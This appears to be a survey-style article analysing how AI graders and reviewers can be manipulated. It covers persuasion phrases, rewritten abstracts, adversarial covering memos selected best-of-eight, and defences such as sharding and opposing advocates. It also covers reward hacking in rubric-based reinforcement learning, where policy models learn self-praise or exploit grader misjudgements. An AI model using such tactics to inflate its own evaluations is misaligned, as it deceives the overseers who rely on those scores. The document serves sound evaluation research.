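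| Authority | Claims an expert's approval | 18 of 24 | 2.49% |
| Flattery | Praises the grader | 16 of 24 | 1.21% |
| Majority | Claims that most people agree | 11 of 24 | 1.41% |
| Pity | Mentions hardship | 7 of 24 | 0.89% |

These effects are frequent but small. A rise of 3.55% on a solution that would otherwise score 3.5 is about an eighth of a point. The averages also leave out the cases in which the score fell. The largest single effect was 8%, for GPT-3.5 on one benchmark, where the average rose from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two techniques had more effect. Consistency and identity together raised Qwen2.5-14B's scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark.

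GPT-4o behaved differently from the other three graders. The average score it gave rose in only 14 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark and fell in the other 28, so a student who used one of the techniques without knowing how GPT-4o responds to it would more likely have lost marks than gained them. Claims of majority support lowered its scores on all six benchmarks, by as much as 6.5%. The paper describes every grader as vulnerable, which is true in the sense that at least one technique raised each grader's scores on at least one benchmark.

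The graders were also lenient before any persuasion. The wrong solutions had average scores between 2.58 and 4.40, depending on the grader and benchmark. Some of those points may be fair credit for correct steps, but the difference between graders was far larger than any increase from persuasion.

Hwang and colleagues then tested a warning to ignore attempts at persuasion and judge only the solution, using one grader, Qwen2.5-14B, and one benchmark. The warning partly reduced the effect of some techniques, including consistency and pity, but did not help against identity or reciprocity. Asking the grader to explain its reasoning first tended to increase the effect, because the grader repeated the persuasive claims in its explanation and then used them to support a higher score.

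### How much pairwise comparison helps

Raina and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison as a defence, while Hwang and colleagues report that persuasion still works when graders compare answers in pairs. The measured effects are of similar size, although the two findings look opposed.

Hwang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B two solutions to each of 100 questions and added persuasive text to only one. Without the text, that solution won 36% of comparisons, lost 41% and tied 23%. With the most effective technique, it won 42%, lost 40.5% and tied 17.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from ties, and a six-point increase in wins is weak evidence with a sample of this size. If a tie counts as half a win, the biggest gain from any technique was 3.75 percentage points. The phrases found by search in the earlier study raised the chance of winning by 1.3 to 7.1 points.

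Both teams found that wording had a small effect on pairwise verdicts, but its effect on absolute scores differed between the studies. The searched phrases pushed absolute scores close to the maximum, and pairwise comparison removed most of that advantage. Persuasion moved absolute scores by only a few per cent, so there was little for pairwise comparison to remove. The evidence supports using pairwise comparison against phrases that a search has tuned to produce a high score, but gives no reason to expect much help against persuasion. Each study's pairwise results come from a single small model.

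Pairwise comparison has other limits as a defence. The constant reply that topped AlpacaEval 2.0 was graded by pairwise comparison. Comparing every text with every other in both orders also takes many more calls, with sixteen summaries needing 240 instead of 16. A grader that has to decide whether an answer is correct or safe often has no second answer to compare it with. Even when it does, the better answer may still be wrong or unsafe.

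### Rewriting only the abstract

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested a form of persuasion that looks like normal editing. They rewrote only the abstracts of scientific papers, about 3.5% of the text of a conference paper. The main experiment used 80 rejected conference papers, half written by humans and half by AI systems. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini reviewed the papers and rated them on a 10-point scale.

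The team used three strategies. One rephrased the abstract without changing its meaning, another wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and the third exaggerated the paper's contribution. For each strategy, they generated multiple versions and kept the one that an AI reviewer rated highest. They then compared eight reviews of the version with the original abstract against eight reviews of the version with the new one.

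With the best of the three strategies, the average rating rose for over 60% of papers. The rise was statistically significant for about 38%, which the team emphasises as the attack success rate. In those cases, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. Gains of this size can turn a borderline rejection into a borderline acceptance.

These gains exclude all the papers on which the attack failed, so they overstate what an average author could expect. Choosing the best of three strategies also makes a chance success more likely. If rewording had no effect, up to 15% of papers could still pass a test at the 5% level after three tries. The observed 38% is well above that, so most of the effect is probably real.

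Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, which is the hardest part of the result to defend as fair grading. A clearer abstract might deserve a better mark for presentation, but the experiments and evidence had not changed. The AI reviewer seems to have treated the abstract's description of the work as evidence about the work itself. The team assumed that human reviewers would judge the two versions to have about the same merit, since only the abstract differed, but did not test this.

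The attack was weaker on longer papers. In the 20 *Nature Communications* articles tested, the abstract is about 1.5% of the text. New abstracts written from a summary succeeded for four of these articles (20%) with Gemini 3 Flash and one (5%) with GPT-5.4 Mini.

A filter has very little to detect in this kind of attack, because the rewritten abstract contains no strange phrases or commands. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the abstracts' perplexity and found that two of the three strategies made no obvious difference, while the third made abstracts only slightly less predictable. A filter strict enough to catch that difference would also flag a lot of honest writing. Comparing the abstract with the paper might expose exaggeration, but not a faithful paraphrase that happens to score better.

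Rules do not help much either, because authors routinely revise abstracts to make a better impression, often with a language model. ICML has even offered authors AI feedback before the submission deadline. If an author generates twenty faithful abstracts and submits the one that a model prefers, a reader cannot tell from the text. The process cost about a dollar and took five minutes per conference paper.

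Other researchers have found similar results with more extensive changes. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers, a practice they call "paper laundering". They also found that AI reviewers agree with one another too much, so adding a second one may offer little protection. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, report that changes to presentation alone can game AI reviewers. They revised parts such as the abstract, related work and discussion, but left the methods, experiments, proofs and numerical results untouched.

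### Do newer models resist?

Many of these graders are old, and there is evidence that better models are less likely to fall for crude tricks. GPT-4 almost never preferred the constant replies that only asked for a high mark. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, commands worked on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus about half as often as on the open models, and GPT-4o lowered its scores in response to most kinds of persuasion.

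This evidence suggests that resistance depends more on a model's capability than on how new it is. GPT-4 (2023) and Claude 3 Opus (early 2024) are both older than the Gemma 3 models, against which attacks succeeded about twice as often. A developer who chooses a small recent model as a cheap grader may therefore get less resistance than an older flagship offered. However, larger models did not reliably resist persuasion better. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-70B raised its scores in more cases than the 8B version. A command that works on GPT-4 in almost a third of attempts is also still a serious problem if the attacker can try again.

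Resisting commands also doesn't protect a grader from a rewritten abstract, which contains no command to refuse. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini are both recent models. Abstracts optimised on one model or review prompt also raised ratings on others, including the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did so less often, but the gains were about as large when they succeeded.

The best counterevidence comes from *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer reviewers and found small average effects. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 conference submissions in full. Each rewrite changed one aspect of the rhetoric, such as how boldly the paper claims novelty, in a favourable or an unfavourable direction. Five AI reviewers then rated the results on a 10-point scale. Favourable rewrites gained 0.16 points on average and unfavourable ones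 lost 0.14. GPT-5.5's ratings moved less than those of most other reviewers, and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly marked down both favourable and unfavourable rewrites.

The two peer-review studies measured different things, so their results are compatible. Li, Wang and colleagues reported the average effect of rewrites that nobody had selected for their scores. The abstract study generated many versions, kept the best and reported gains only where the attack succeeded. If rewording raises the rating for some versions and lowers it for others, the average effect can be close to zero while an author can still gain by testing drafts privately and submitting the best one. Neither study ran that selection on GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 5, so it is uncertain how much it would raise their ratings.

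The newer study also casts some doubt on the abstract study's claim that papers with low initial ratings are the easiest to inflate. Li, Wang and colleagues saw low ratings rise and high ratings fall after rewriting, and they note that part of this may be regression to the mean, because an unusually low first rating tends to rise on a second reading even if the text is no better.

They also tried a stricter review prompt, similar to the warning in the mathematics experiment. It demanded concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Average ratings fell by 1.36 points, and a developer who saw only that drop could easily conclude that the prompt had worked. But the reviewers remained about as sensitive to wording as before.

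This sensitivity to wording can do harm even when no one is attacking the grader. Rewriting a paper to state its novelty more cautiously lowered its rating by 0.35 points on average, while a bolder rewrite raised it by 0.19. An author who hedges honestly can therefore score lower than one who doesn't, even if neither has thought about how wording affects an AI reviewer's rating.

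## Too many criteria in one reading

When one call asks an AI grader for a hundred verdicts, the grader may more often rely on a description of the work instead of checking it, for example by taking a paper's abstract as evidence about its experiments. Long rubrics can require that many verdicts, and sending the whole rubric at once is cheaper than resending the submission for every criterion.

In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) argue that an overloaded grader checks some criteria against the submission and judges the others by surface cues, such as a covering note that claims success. A grader's decision load is the number of verdicts it must return in one call. Sharding reduces this load by splitting the criteria into small groups and grading each group in a separate call. Every call still contains the whole submission,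 so the grader can use evidence from anywhere in it.

### Separating decision load from compute

Ten calls give a grader more computation than one, which could improve its verdicts even if the groups of criteria were no smaller. The paper defines four arrangements to separate the effect of computation from the effect of group size. The table applies them to an invented rubric of 100 criteria, with a budget of 1,000 tokens for an ordinary call.

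| Arrangement | Calls | Verdicts per call | Tokens per call | Total tokens | Tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| One call, full budget | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Repeated full calls | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Sharded calls | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

The full-budget call and the sharded calls both allow 10,000 tokens in total and 100 for each verdict. They differ only in how many verdicts each call has to return, so a difference in accuracy points to decision load. Repeated full calls use the same total to produce ten verdicts on every criterion. Comparing them with the sharded calls would show whether sharding beats an ordinary vote, but the paper reports no separate results for the repeated calls.

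The main test used PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce published machine-learning research and experts mark the submissions against long lists of small criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 graded one submission, Stay on Topic, at five loads, meaning five different numbers of criteria per call. Each sharded call covered a single criterion. The figures are kappa scores, which measure agreement between Claude's marks and the experts'.

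| Criteria | Sharded calls | One call, full budget | One call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.748 | 0.708 | 0.631 |
| 16 | 0.731 | 0.691 | 0.671 |
| 32 | 0.757 | 0.636 | 0.569 |
| 64 | 0.746 | 0.632 | 0.599 |
| 116 | 0.789 | 0.598 | 0.604 |

Over all five loads, sharding beat the full-budget call by 0.142, with a 95% interval from 0.107 to 0.178. At 116 criteria, the larger budget did not help. The ordinary single call does not seem to run out of capacity as the list grows, since it was already weak at eight criteria and hardly worse at 116. Running out of capacity better describes the full-budget call, whose kappa fell from 0.708 to 0.598.

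The token budgets also matched less closely than the design suggests. The full-budget call was limited to 8,000 output tokens, or about 69 for each of the 116 criteria, while each sharded call had 1,500 for its one criterion. Another result suggests that this mismatch doesn't explain the whole gain. On the same submission, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.860 with 32 criteria per call and 0.697 with all 116 in one call. At 32 criteria per call, four calls cover the rubric, and at the usual limit of 1,500 tokens each, their combined budget is 6,000 tokens, less than the full-budget call's 8,000.

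Groups of 32 also did better than grading one criterion at a time, which reached 0.734 and used 23 times as many input tokens because every call includes the submission again. The paper therefore recommends groups as large as the grader can handle.

Sharding can partly make up for a weaker model. On Stay on Topic, sharded Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.75 in a separate run, while the stronger Opus 4.6 reached 0.68 in one ordinary call and 0.75 with the full budget. But sharding can't make a grader reliable if it handles the material badly. On a submission with 174 criteria, Sonnet's kappa was 0.046 in one call and 0.165 when sharded, which is still close to chance.

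A cheaper alternative is to use a single call and have the grader fill in a table with a supporting quotation and a verdict for each criterion. With Opus 4.8, this nearly matched sharding at 16 criteria (0.671 against 0.690). At 116 criteria it reached 0.570, below both the plain single call (0.619) and groups of four (0.743).

The gain from sharding was smaller in law. JudgmentBench contains legal work that lawyers graded against professional rubrics, and Akinwande and colleagues also gave the grader the full source contract, which had a median length of 34,000 tokens. Opus 4.8's kappa was 0.672 with four criteria per call and 0.538 with twenty. With each task's complete list of criteria, its kappa was 0.612 in one call, 0.628 in one call with the full budget and 0.655 in groups of four. Groups of four beat the full-budget call by 0.027, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.052 over thirteen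 tasks, which barely excludes zero.

### Which verdicts lack support

To see how a grader handles too many criteria at once, the team had Sonnet 4.6 give the evidence behind each verdict and mark whether it had checked the criterion. With 174 criteria in one call, it marked 84% as unchecked. On a different submission with 45 criteria, it marked 73% as unchecked.

These are the model's own reports of what it checked, and they can be wrong. On Stay on Topic, which has 116 criteria, the same model reported checking everything. Yet sharding raised its kappa there from 0.59 to 0.75, so either the report was inaccurate or the gain had some other cause. The number of criteria also can't be the only thing that overloads a grader, because the list of 45 produced far more unchecked verdicts than the list of 116.

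On the two submissions with low coverage, the grader wrongly rejected 74% and 88% of the criteria that the experts had marked as met, and it accepted almost none of the unmet ones. The authors' explanation is that the grader rejects by default when nothing it reads argues for acceptance, so these verdicts have little to do with the submission. If they are right, a document that does argue for acceptance could reverse these verdicts, even though wrongly rejecting criteria looks safer for oversight than wrongly accepting them.

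### Choosing the best of eight reports

The attack on PaperBench changed only a covering report, written as if by the submission's author, which argued that every criterion was met. The submission and the experts' marks stayed the same. An adversary model, which never saw those marks, wrote eight versions of the report and kept the one that led the grader to accept the most criteria.

The table gives false acceptance rates for unmet criteria, with Opus 4.8 as both grader and adversary. Each test used 24 criteria from a submission.

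| Submission | One call, one report | One call, best of eight | Sharded, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinn | 8.0% | 30.3% | 4.2% |
| All-in-one | 15.2% | 40.8% | 36.2% |
| Rice | 16.6% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Stay on Topic | 3.4% | 7.1% | 4.4% |

Sharding removed the attack's effect completely on Pinn, by far the best of the four results. The average reduction was 9 percentage points. On All-in-one, the sharded grader still accepted more than a third of the unmet criteria, over twice the rate of a single call that received one unselected report. The paper's text also slightly overstates the attack's strength. It claims that the rate at least doubled on every submission, but on Rice the rate rose by about half.

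With Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, the average reduction was similar, at 10 points. This time the largest reduction was for Rice, from 39.3% to 17.2%, and the reduction for Pinn was much smaller, from 15.4% to 10.3%. Sharding helped in all eight comparisons, but each used six samples of criteria, so a developer could not predict how much it would help on a new submission.

Lower false acceptance would be of little use if the sharded grader just rejected more of everything. With Opus 4.8 on Stay on Topic, false acceptance fell from 7.1% to 4.4%, and wrongful rejection of met criteria also fell, from 28.8% to 9.9%. With Sonnet on All-in-one, however, wrongful rejections rose from 52.8% to 60.6%.

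The same kind of attack also fooled a grader that was not overloaded. When Sonnet 4.6 reviewed software patches, choosing the best of eight descriptions raised the share of defective patches it cleared from 12% to 44%. Sharding did not reliably help, because reviewing several independent patches together had not harmed the grader's judgment. A selected report's success therefore does not by itself show that the grader was overloaded.

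### Arguments aimed at each criterion

Suppose a rubric requires a contract review to warn the client about an unlimited liability clause. The review does not, but a covering memo quotes a sentence about "commercial exposure" and argues that it amounts to the warning. A grader that skips this criterion may mark it as met because the memo sounds confident. Sharding, which grades each criterion in a separate call, makes the grader more likely to consider it, but the grader will still see a plausible argument for acceptance and no counterargument.

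Adding an opposing advocate helps the grader. Akinwande and colleagues tested this on JudgmentBench with compliance memos arguing that the legal work met every criterion. The adversary wrote six memos for each piece of work and kept the one that the single-call grader accepted most. For each criterion, one call wrote a rebuttal that named what was missing, wrong or unsupported. Another call then read the work, the memo and the rebuttal, and gave the verdict.

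| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, false acceptance | Opus 4.8, false rejection | Sonnet 4.6, false acceptance | Sonnet 4.6, false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, no memo | 33.0% | not reported | 41.3% | 1.6% |
| One call, attacked | 50.5% | 3.8% | 82.9% | 1.6% |
| Sharded, attacked | 40.2% | 5.7% | 78.5% | not reported |
| Three sceptical graders, attacked | 36.5% | 6.5% | 71.2% | 3.9% |
| Opposing advocate, attacked | 16.3% | 26.2% | 26.3% | 23.8% |

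The three sceptical graders each demanded evidence and then voted, but none wrote a case against the memo. Their small effect suggests that the rebuttal matters more than a stricter attitude or extra opinions. Sonnet's results also show that sharding does little against this attack when the grader is easy to persuade.

With opposition, both models rejected about a quarter of the criteria that the work met. Opposition was still clearly worthwhile for Sonnet, whose kappa was 0.490, compared with 0.182 for the attacked single call. For Opus, kappa was 0.551 with opposition and 0.574 with sharding alone, so overall agreement with the lawyers did not improve. Opposition also lowered sharded Sonnet's kappa from 0.738 to 0.601 on PaperBench, where there was no attack. Opposition therefore suits cases where someone has a motive to mislead the grader and a false acceptance is much worse than a false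 rejection.

When an advocate and a sceptic each gave verdicts and a third call decided wherever they differed, most of the protection was lost. False acceptance with Opus was 40.9%, about the same as with sharding alone.

These tests also somewhat favoured the defences, because the adversary had chosen each memo for its effect on the undefended grader. In a harder version, the adversary worked against each defence separately for five rounds. After each round, it was told which criteria the grader still rejected and rewrote the memo to target them. With Opus 4.8 as both adversary and grader, the single call accepted 52% of the unmet criteria in at least one round, the sharded grader accepted 55%, and the grader with an opposing advocate accepted 39%. With Sonnet, the figures were 96%, 96% and 56%.

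Sharding alone gave no protection against an attacker who could keep adjusting. Opposition did better, but it still let through more than a third of the unmet criteria with Opus and rejected 24% to 31% of the met ones. The Opus results come from only twelve pieces of work per defence.

The five-round figures combine successes from different memos. In the final round, the memo submitted to the sharded Opus grader got 20% of the unmet criteria accepted, compared with 24% for the grader with an opposing advocate. The cumulative rate matters if a criterion that passes once stays passed, or if a single wrong acceptance does damage. If the grader judges only the final submission, the final-round rate matters, and by that measure the opposing advocate showed no advantage in this test.

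### A formula for spotting a failure

Akinwande and colleagues summarise their explanation in a formula for the chance that a grader flags a criterion that the work fails:

chance of flagging = ρ × *g*(*b*/*n*) × *h*(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of verdicts in the call, *b* is the call's budget, and recoverability, ρ, is the chance that the evidence can expose the failure at all. The function *g* rises or stays flat as the budget per verdict grows. The function *h* stays near 1 while the load is within the grader's capacity and falls once the load exceeds it.

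In a hypothetical example, a rubric has 40 criteria and a failure has a recoverability of 0.9. The value of *g* is 0.8 at 100 tokens per verdict and 1 at 400 tokens, while *h* is 0.5 for 40 verdicts and 1 for 10 verdicts.

| Arrangement | *n* | *b* | *b*/*n* | Calculation | Chance of flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 40 | 4,000 | 100 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 36% |
| One call, full budget | 40 | 16,000 | 400 | 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 | 45% |
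| Four sharded calls | 10 | 4,000 | 400 | 0.9 × 1 × 1 | 90% |

Quadrupling the single call's token budget improves *g* but leaves *h* at 0.5, while sharding uses the same 16,000 tokens and improves both. If the submission contained so little evidence that ρ was 0.2, no arrangement could raise the chance above 20%. A persuasive memo can mislead even a grader that has enough tokens and few enough criteria. Because the memo doesn't act through *g* or *h*, the formula predicts that sharding won't protect against it.

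The evidence for the formula itself is thin. The team fitted it to twelve results from an artificial task, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, checked lists of multiplications at three loads and four budgets. The fit explained 91% of the variation in those results. But a single call with a larger budget and an instruction to work step by step reached perfect agreement at every load, so sharding was unnecessary for this task.

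The formula also covers only failures that the grader catches, not satisfied criteria that it wrongly rejects. By the formula alone, the smallest groups would be best, since *h* never rises with load. Yet Sonnet's kappa was better with 32 criteria per call than with one, though kappa counts both kinds of error. A developer would have to find the best group size by testing the grader on examples already marked by experts.

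### When smaller groups bring no benefit

The patches that Sonnet reviewed were independent, and the grader could judge each one by reading it directly. In a separate test with Opus 4.8, accuracy rose slightly as the bundle grew from 8 patches to 64, and sharding the larger bundles lowered it slightly. Sharding also made little difference when graders checked statements from a biography against the person's Wikipedia article, even at thirty statements per call. The statements all concerned one article, but each was easy to check. The large gains from sharding came on criteria that required understanding a whole research submission.

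The load also has to exceed what the particular grader can handle. Akinwande and colleagues tested this on clinical trials, using the dataset from *ROBoto2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025). Experts had filled in a standard questionnaire by hand for 245 trials involving children. The questionnaire has 22 questions about whether a trial's methods could have biased its results, for instance through missing data or selective reporting, and takes a trained reviewer more than half an hour per trial.

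On 50 of these trials, Haiku 4.5's kappa with the experts was 0.340 when it answered all the questions in one call. It was still 0.340 with a full budget, but rose to 0.416 with one question per call. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.470 in one call and 0.458 with one question per call. Opus 4.8 also showed no clear gain from separate calls over an ordinary single call, and in another comparison its kappa was 0.053 lower with one question per call than with a full-budget call.

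The paper concludes that 22 questions are within the stronger models' capacity. Another possible explanation is that the experts disagreed with each other. Chintalapati and colleagues had two annotators independently assess the same 20 trials with help from a language model, and the annotators' kappa was only 0.40. That figure counts skipped questions as a separate category, so it is not exactly comparable with Sonnet's, but it suggests that Sonnet already agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. Sharding could therefore have improved Sonnet's reading without raising its kappa much.

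### Other studies of criteria per call

Newer graders also benefit little from separate calls when the rubric is short. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of human-graded material, with about five criteria per item on average. Accuracy differed clearly between whole-rubric and single-criterion calls in only four of 27 combinations of grader and dataset. On learner essays, Luna and Gemini were about six percentage points more accurate when given the whole rubric at once. Judging criteria separately also cost up to 1.8 times as much. The results fit the claim that sharding does little when there are few criteria, but they don't show how these graders would handle a hundred.

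The best independent support for the idea that graders are less accurate when they judge many criteria at once comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They compared one call per criterion with one call for the whole rubric, using questions from medicine and science. Putting all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and the effect was larger for the small grader, Qwen2.5-3B, than for GPT-OSS-20B. However, they measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models, not against expert verdicts.

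Qwen2.5-3B also became more lenient when it had to judge the whole rubric at once. It accepted more criteria at every position in the list, though the increase was smallest near the end. Sonnet 4.6 had mostly erred toward strictness on PaperBench when no covering report was present. Whether an overloaded grader becomes too lenient or too strict therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, so a developer can't assume that it will reject criteria it has not checked.

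Zhang and colleagues did not give the single call the combined budget of the separate calls, and they did not test an adversary. No independent study seems to have repeated either part of the sharding experiment. The evidence that extra budget can't replace smaller groups and that sharding weakens an attack therefore seems to come from one preprint, which used only Claude models as graders.

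## When the grade is used to train another model

In the sharding experiments, an adversary wrote eight covering reports and kept the one that the grader accepted most. Reinforcement learning applies similar selection to a policy model at every training step.

### How a rare error becomes a habit

In each training step, the policy model writes several answers to each question in a batch, and the grader scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the model so that answers scoring above the average for their question become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. The adjusted model writes the answers for the next step, so anything it has just learned to do more often gets more chances to earn a reward.

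The four main studies in this section use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which also divides each difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard question. Seven are genuine attempts that fail, and they score 0. The eighth is no better, but the grader wrongly accepts it and gives it 1. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the eighth answer gets a value of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The update therefore favours the wrongly accepted answer seven times as strongly as it discourages each of the others.

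Such answers can be rare at first. With 64 questions and eight answers to each, a behaviour found in 1% of answers turns up about five times per step. If every step raised the odds of the behaviour by 5%, it would grow from 1% of answers to 50% in about 94 steps and to 99% in about 188. Real training is less regular, but an error that hardly changes a grader's average accuracy can still come to affect nearly every answer. Further training may not undo this, because once all eight answers to a question use the same trick and get the same score, none scores above average and the scores no longer change the model.

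A model can learn to exploit a grader without intending to. The training algorithm receives only answers and scores, so it reinforces an answer that gets an undeserved high score by accident just as it would reinforce a deliberate deception. The model that ended up replying "Thought Process:" to almost every question may have had no aim at all.

A bad answer can score well on a rubric because the grader misjudged a criterion or because the rubric left out something that matters. Suppose the rubric for the train question asks for the speed, the division and the unit. If an answer gives 62 km/h instead of 72 and the grader marks the speed as correct, the grader has made an error that more careful reading would fix. If an answer meets all three criteria but adds that no train can go faster than 100 km/h, even a careful grader would still award full marks, because no criterion covers false claims.

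### The over-optimisation laws of 2022

Before rubrics were common, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how training against a flawed score goes wrong. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, networks that output a single number for an answer. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the team used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" models on the gold model's judgments, optimised a policy model against a proxy, and then checked the policy model's answers with the gold model.

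They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy model stays the same, and the proxy picks the best of *n* answers. The other way was reinforcement learning. The gold score *R* followed a different curve in each case:

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The variable *d* is the distance from the starting model, calculated as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. The constant α reflects how much true quality the optimisation gains early on, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both constants are fitted to data and differ between the two methods.

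In the best-of-*n* formula, true quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality would rise to 1.25 at *d* = 2.5, return to 0 at *d* = 5 and then become negative. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy's score keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady improvement.

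Larger proxies allowed more real improvement before the decline. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping training early.

The gold model was itself a model, and the proxies output a number instead of judging written criteria, so the fitted constants don't carry over to today's rubric graders. Later studies kept the idea of a second, better grader. For example, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has both the training grader and a stronger model from another family grade each test answer, and counts the criteria that only the training grader accepts. *Rubric Dropout* cautions that the stronger model is not ground truth either.

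### Planting a fault and watching training find it

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows in advance which faults the grader has, so it is hard to tell when the policy model is exploiting one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known fault. They trained a small policy model, Qwen3-4B, and used the larger Qwen3.5-27B to grade answers against the rubric and, separately, to check them for a particular feature. Any answer with that feature received a bonus of 0.5. The feature was certain words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed layout.

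The team tried each feature on instruction-following tasks and on health conversations. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell. In the other two, it did not learn to add blessings in the instruction tasks or to use the fixed layout in the health conversations, probably because it hardly ever produced them there and training had little to reinforce.

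A fault in the grader therefore matters only if the policy model comes across it. To see what makes that likely, the team used the first 60 steps of each run to calculate an odds ratio, which is the odds of the feature in good answers divided by its odds in poor ones. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Tasks | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
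|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Fixed layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Certain words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

Exploitation began earlier when good answers already tended to contain the feature. Rewarding good answers also reinforces other things they have in common, so the feature can become common before the bonus has had much effect. This is based on only six runs, but if the pattern holds, the faults exploited first in training are also the hardest to notice, because the feature at first looks like part of a good answer.

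The behaviour then spread faster when the model could produce it more easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed layout in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%. The layout spread much more slowly than the rest, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference to how fast it spread.

The study measured true quality by the rubric score without the bonus and by separate benchmarks. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7, a model trained without any planted fault scored 33.3, and the model that had learned self-praise scored 23.7. On the health benchmark, self-praise also lowered the score, from 42.8 before training to 36.1. The models that had learned to use certain words and blessings still improved on that benchmark, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, but by less than the model trained without a planted fault,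 which reached 47.4.

Wang and colleagues offer a way to detect exploitation but no way to fix it. Their detector is an AI agent that reads the training log, compares early answers with late ones and estimates when exploitation began. Its best version recognised all six cases and misjudged the starting point by 20 steps on average, mostly because of one run. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Every run contained a single planted fault that always rewarded exploitation, so real faults may be harder to detect, and the experiment cannot show which faults do the most damage in ordinary training.

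### When the grader misjudges criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studied faults that nobody had planted. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between the training score and the panel's score came from the graders.

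Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to accept. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. If the grader newly accepts ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
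|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, wrong acceptances made up only 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts. By the end of training, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the answers the grader had newly accepted. The figures differ because training selects for answers that the grader misjudges. Policy models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so the problem was not limited to a small model.

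The graders made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They marked a criterion with several parts as met when the answer met only some of them, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both.

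Some of the panel's rejections are wrong. The team also compared the graders with human experts on a separate set of answers, using macro-F1, which averages accuracy on passes and fails. GPT-4o-mini scored 74.5 to 76.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and the panel members 79.4 to 81.3. Since GPT-OSS-120B scored close to the panel members, some of the exploitation counted against it may be the panel's error.

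The damage under GPT-4o-mini also appeared on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians and graded by a different model. The policy model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The GPT-4o-mini result resembles the rise and fall seen in 2022, although the team ran each combination of grader and subject only once.

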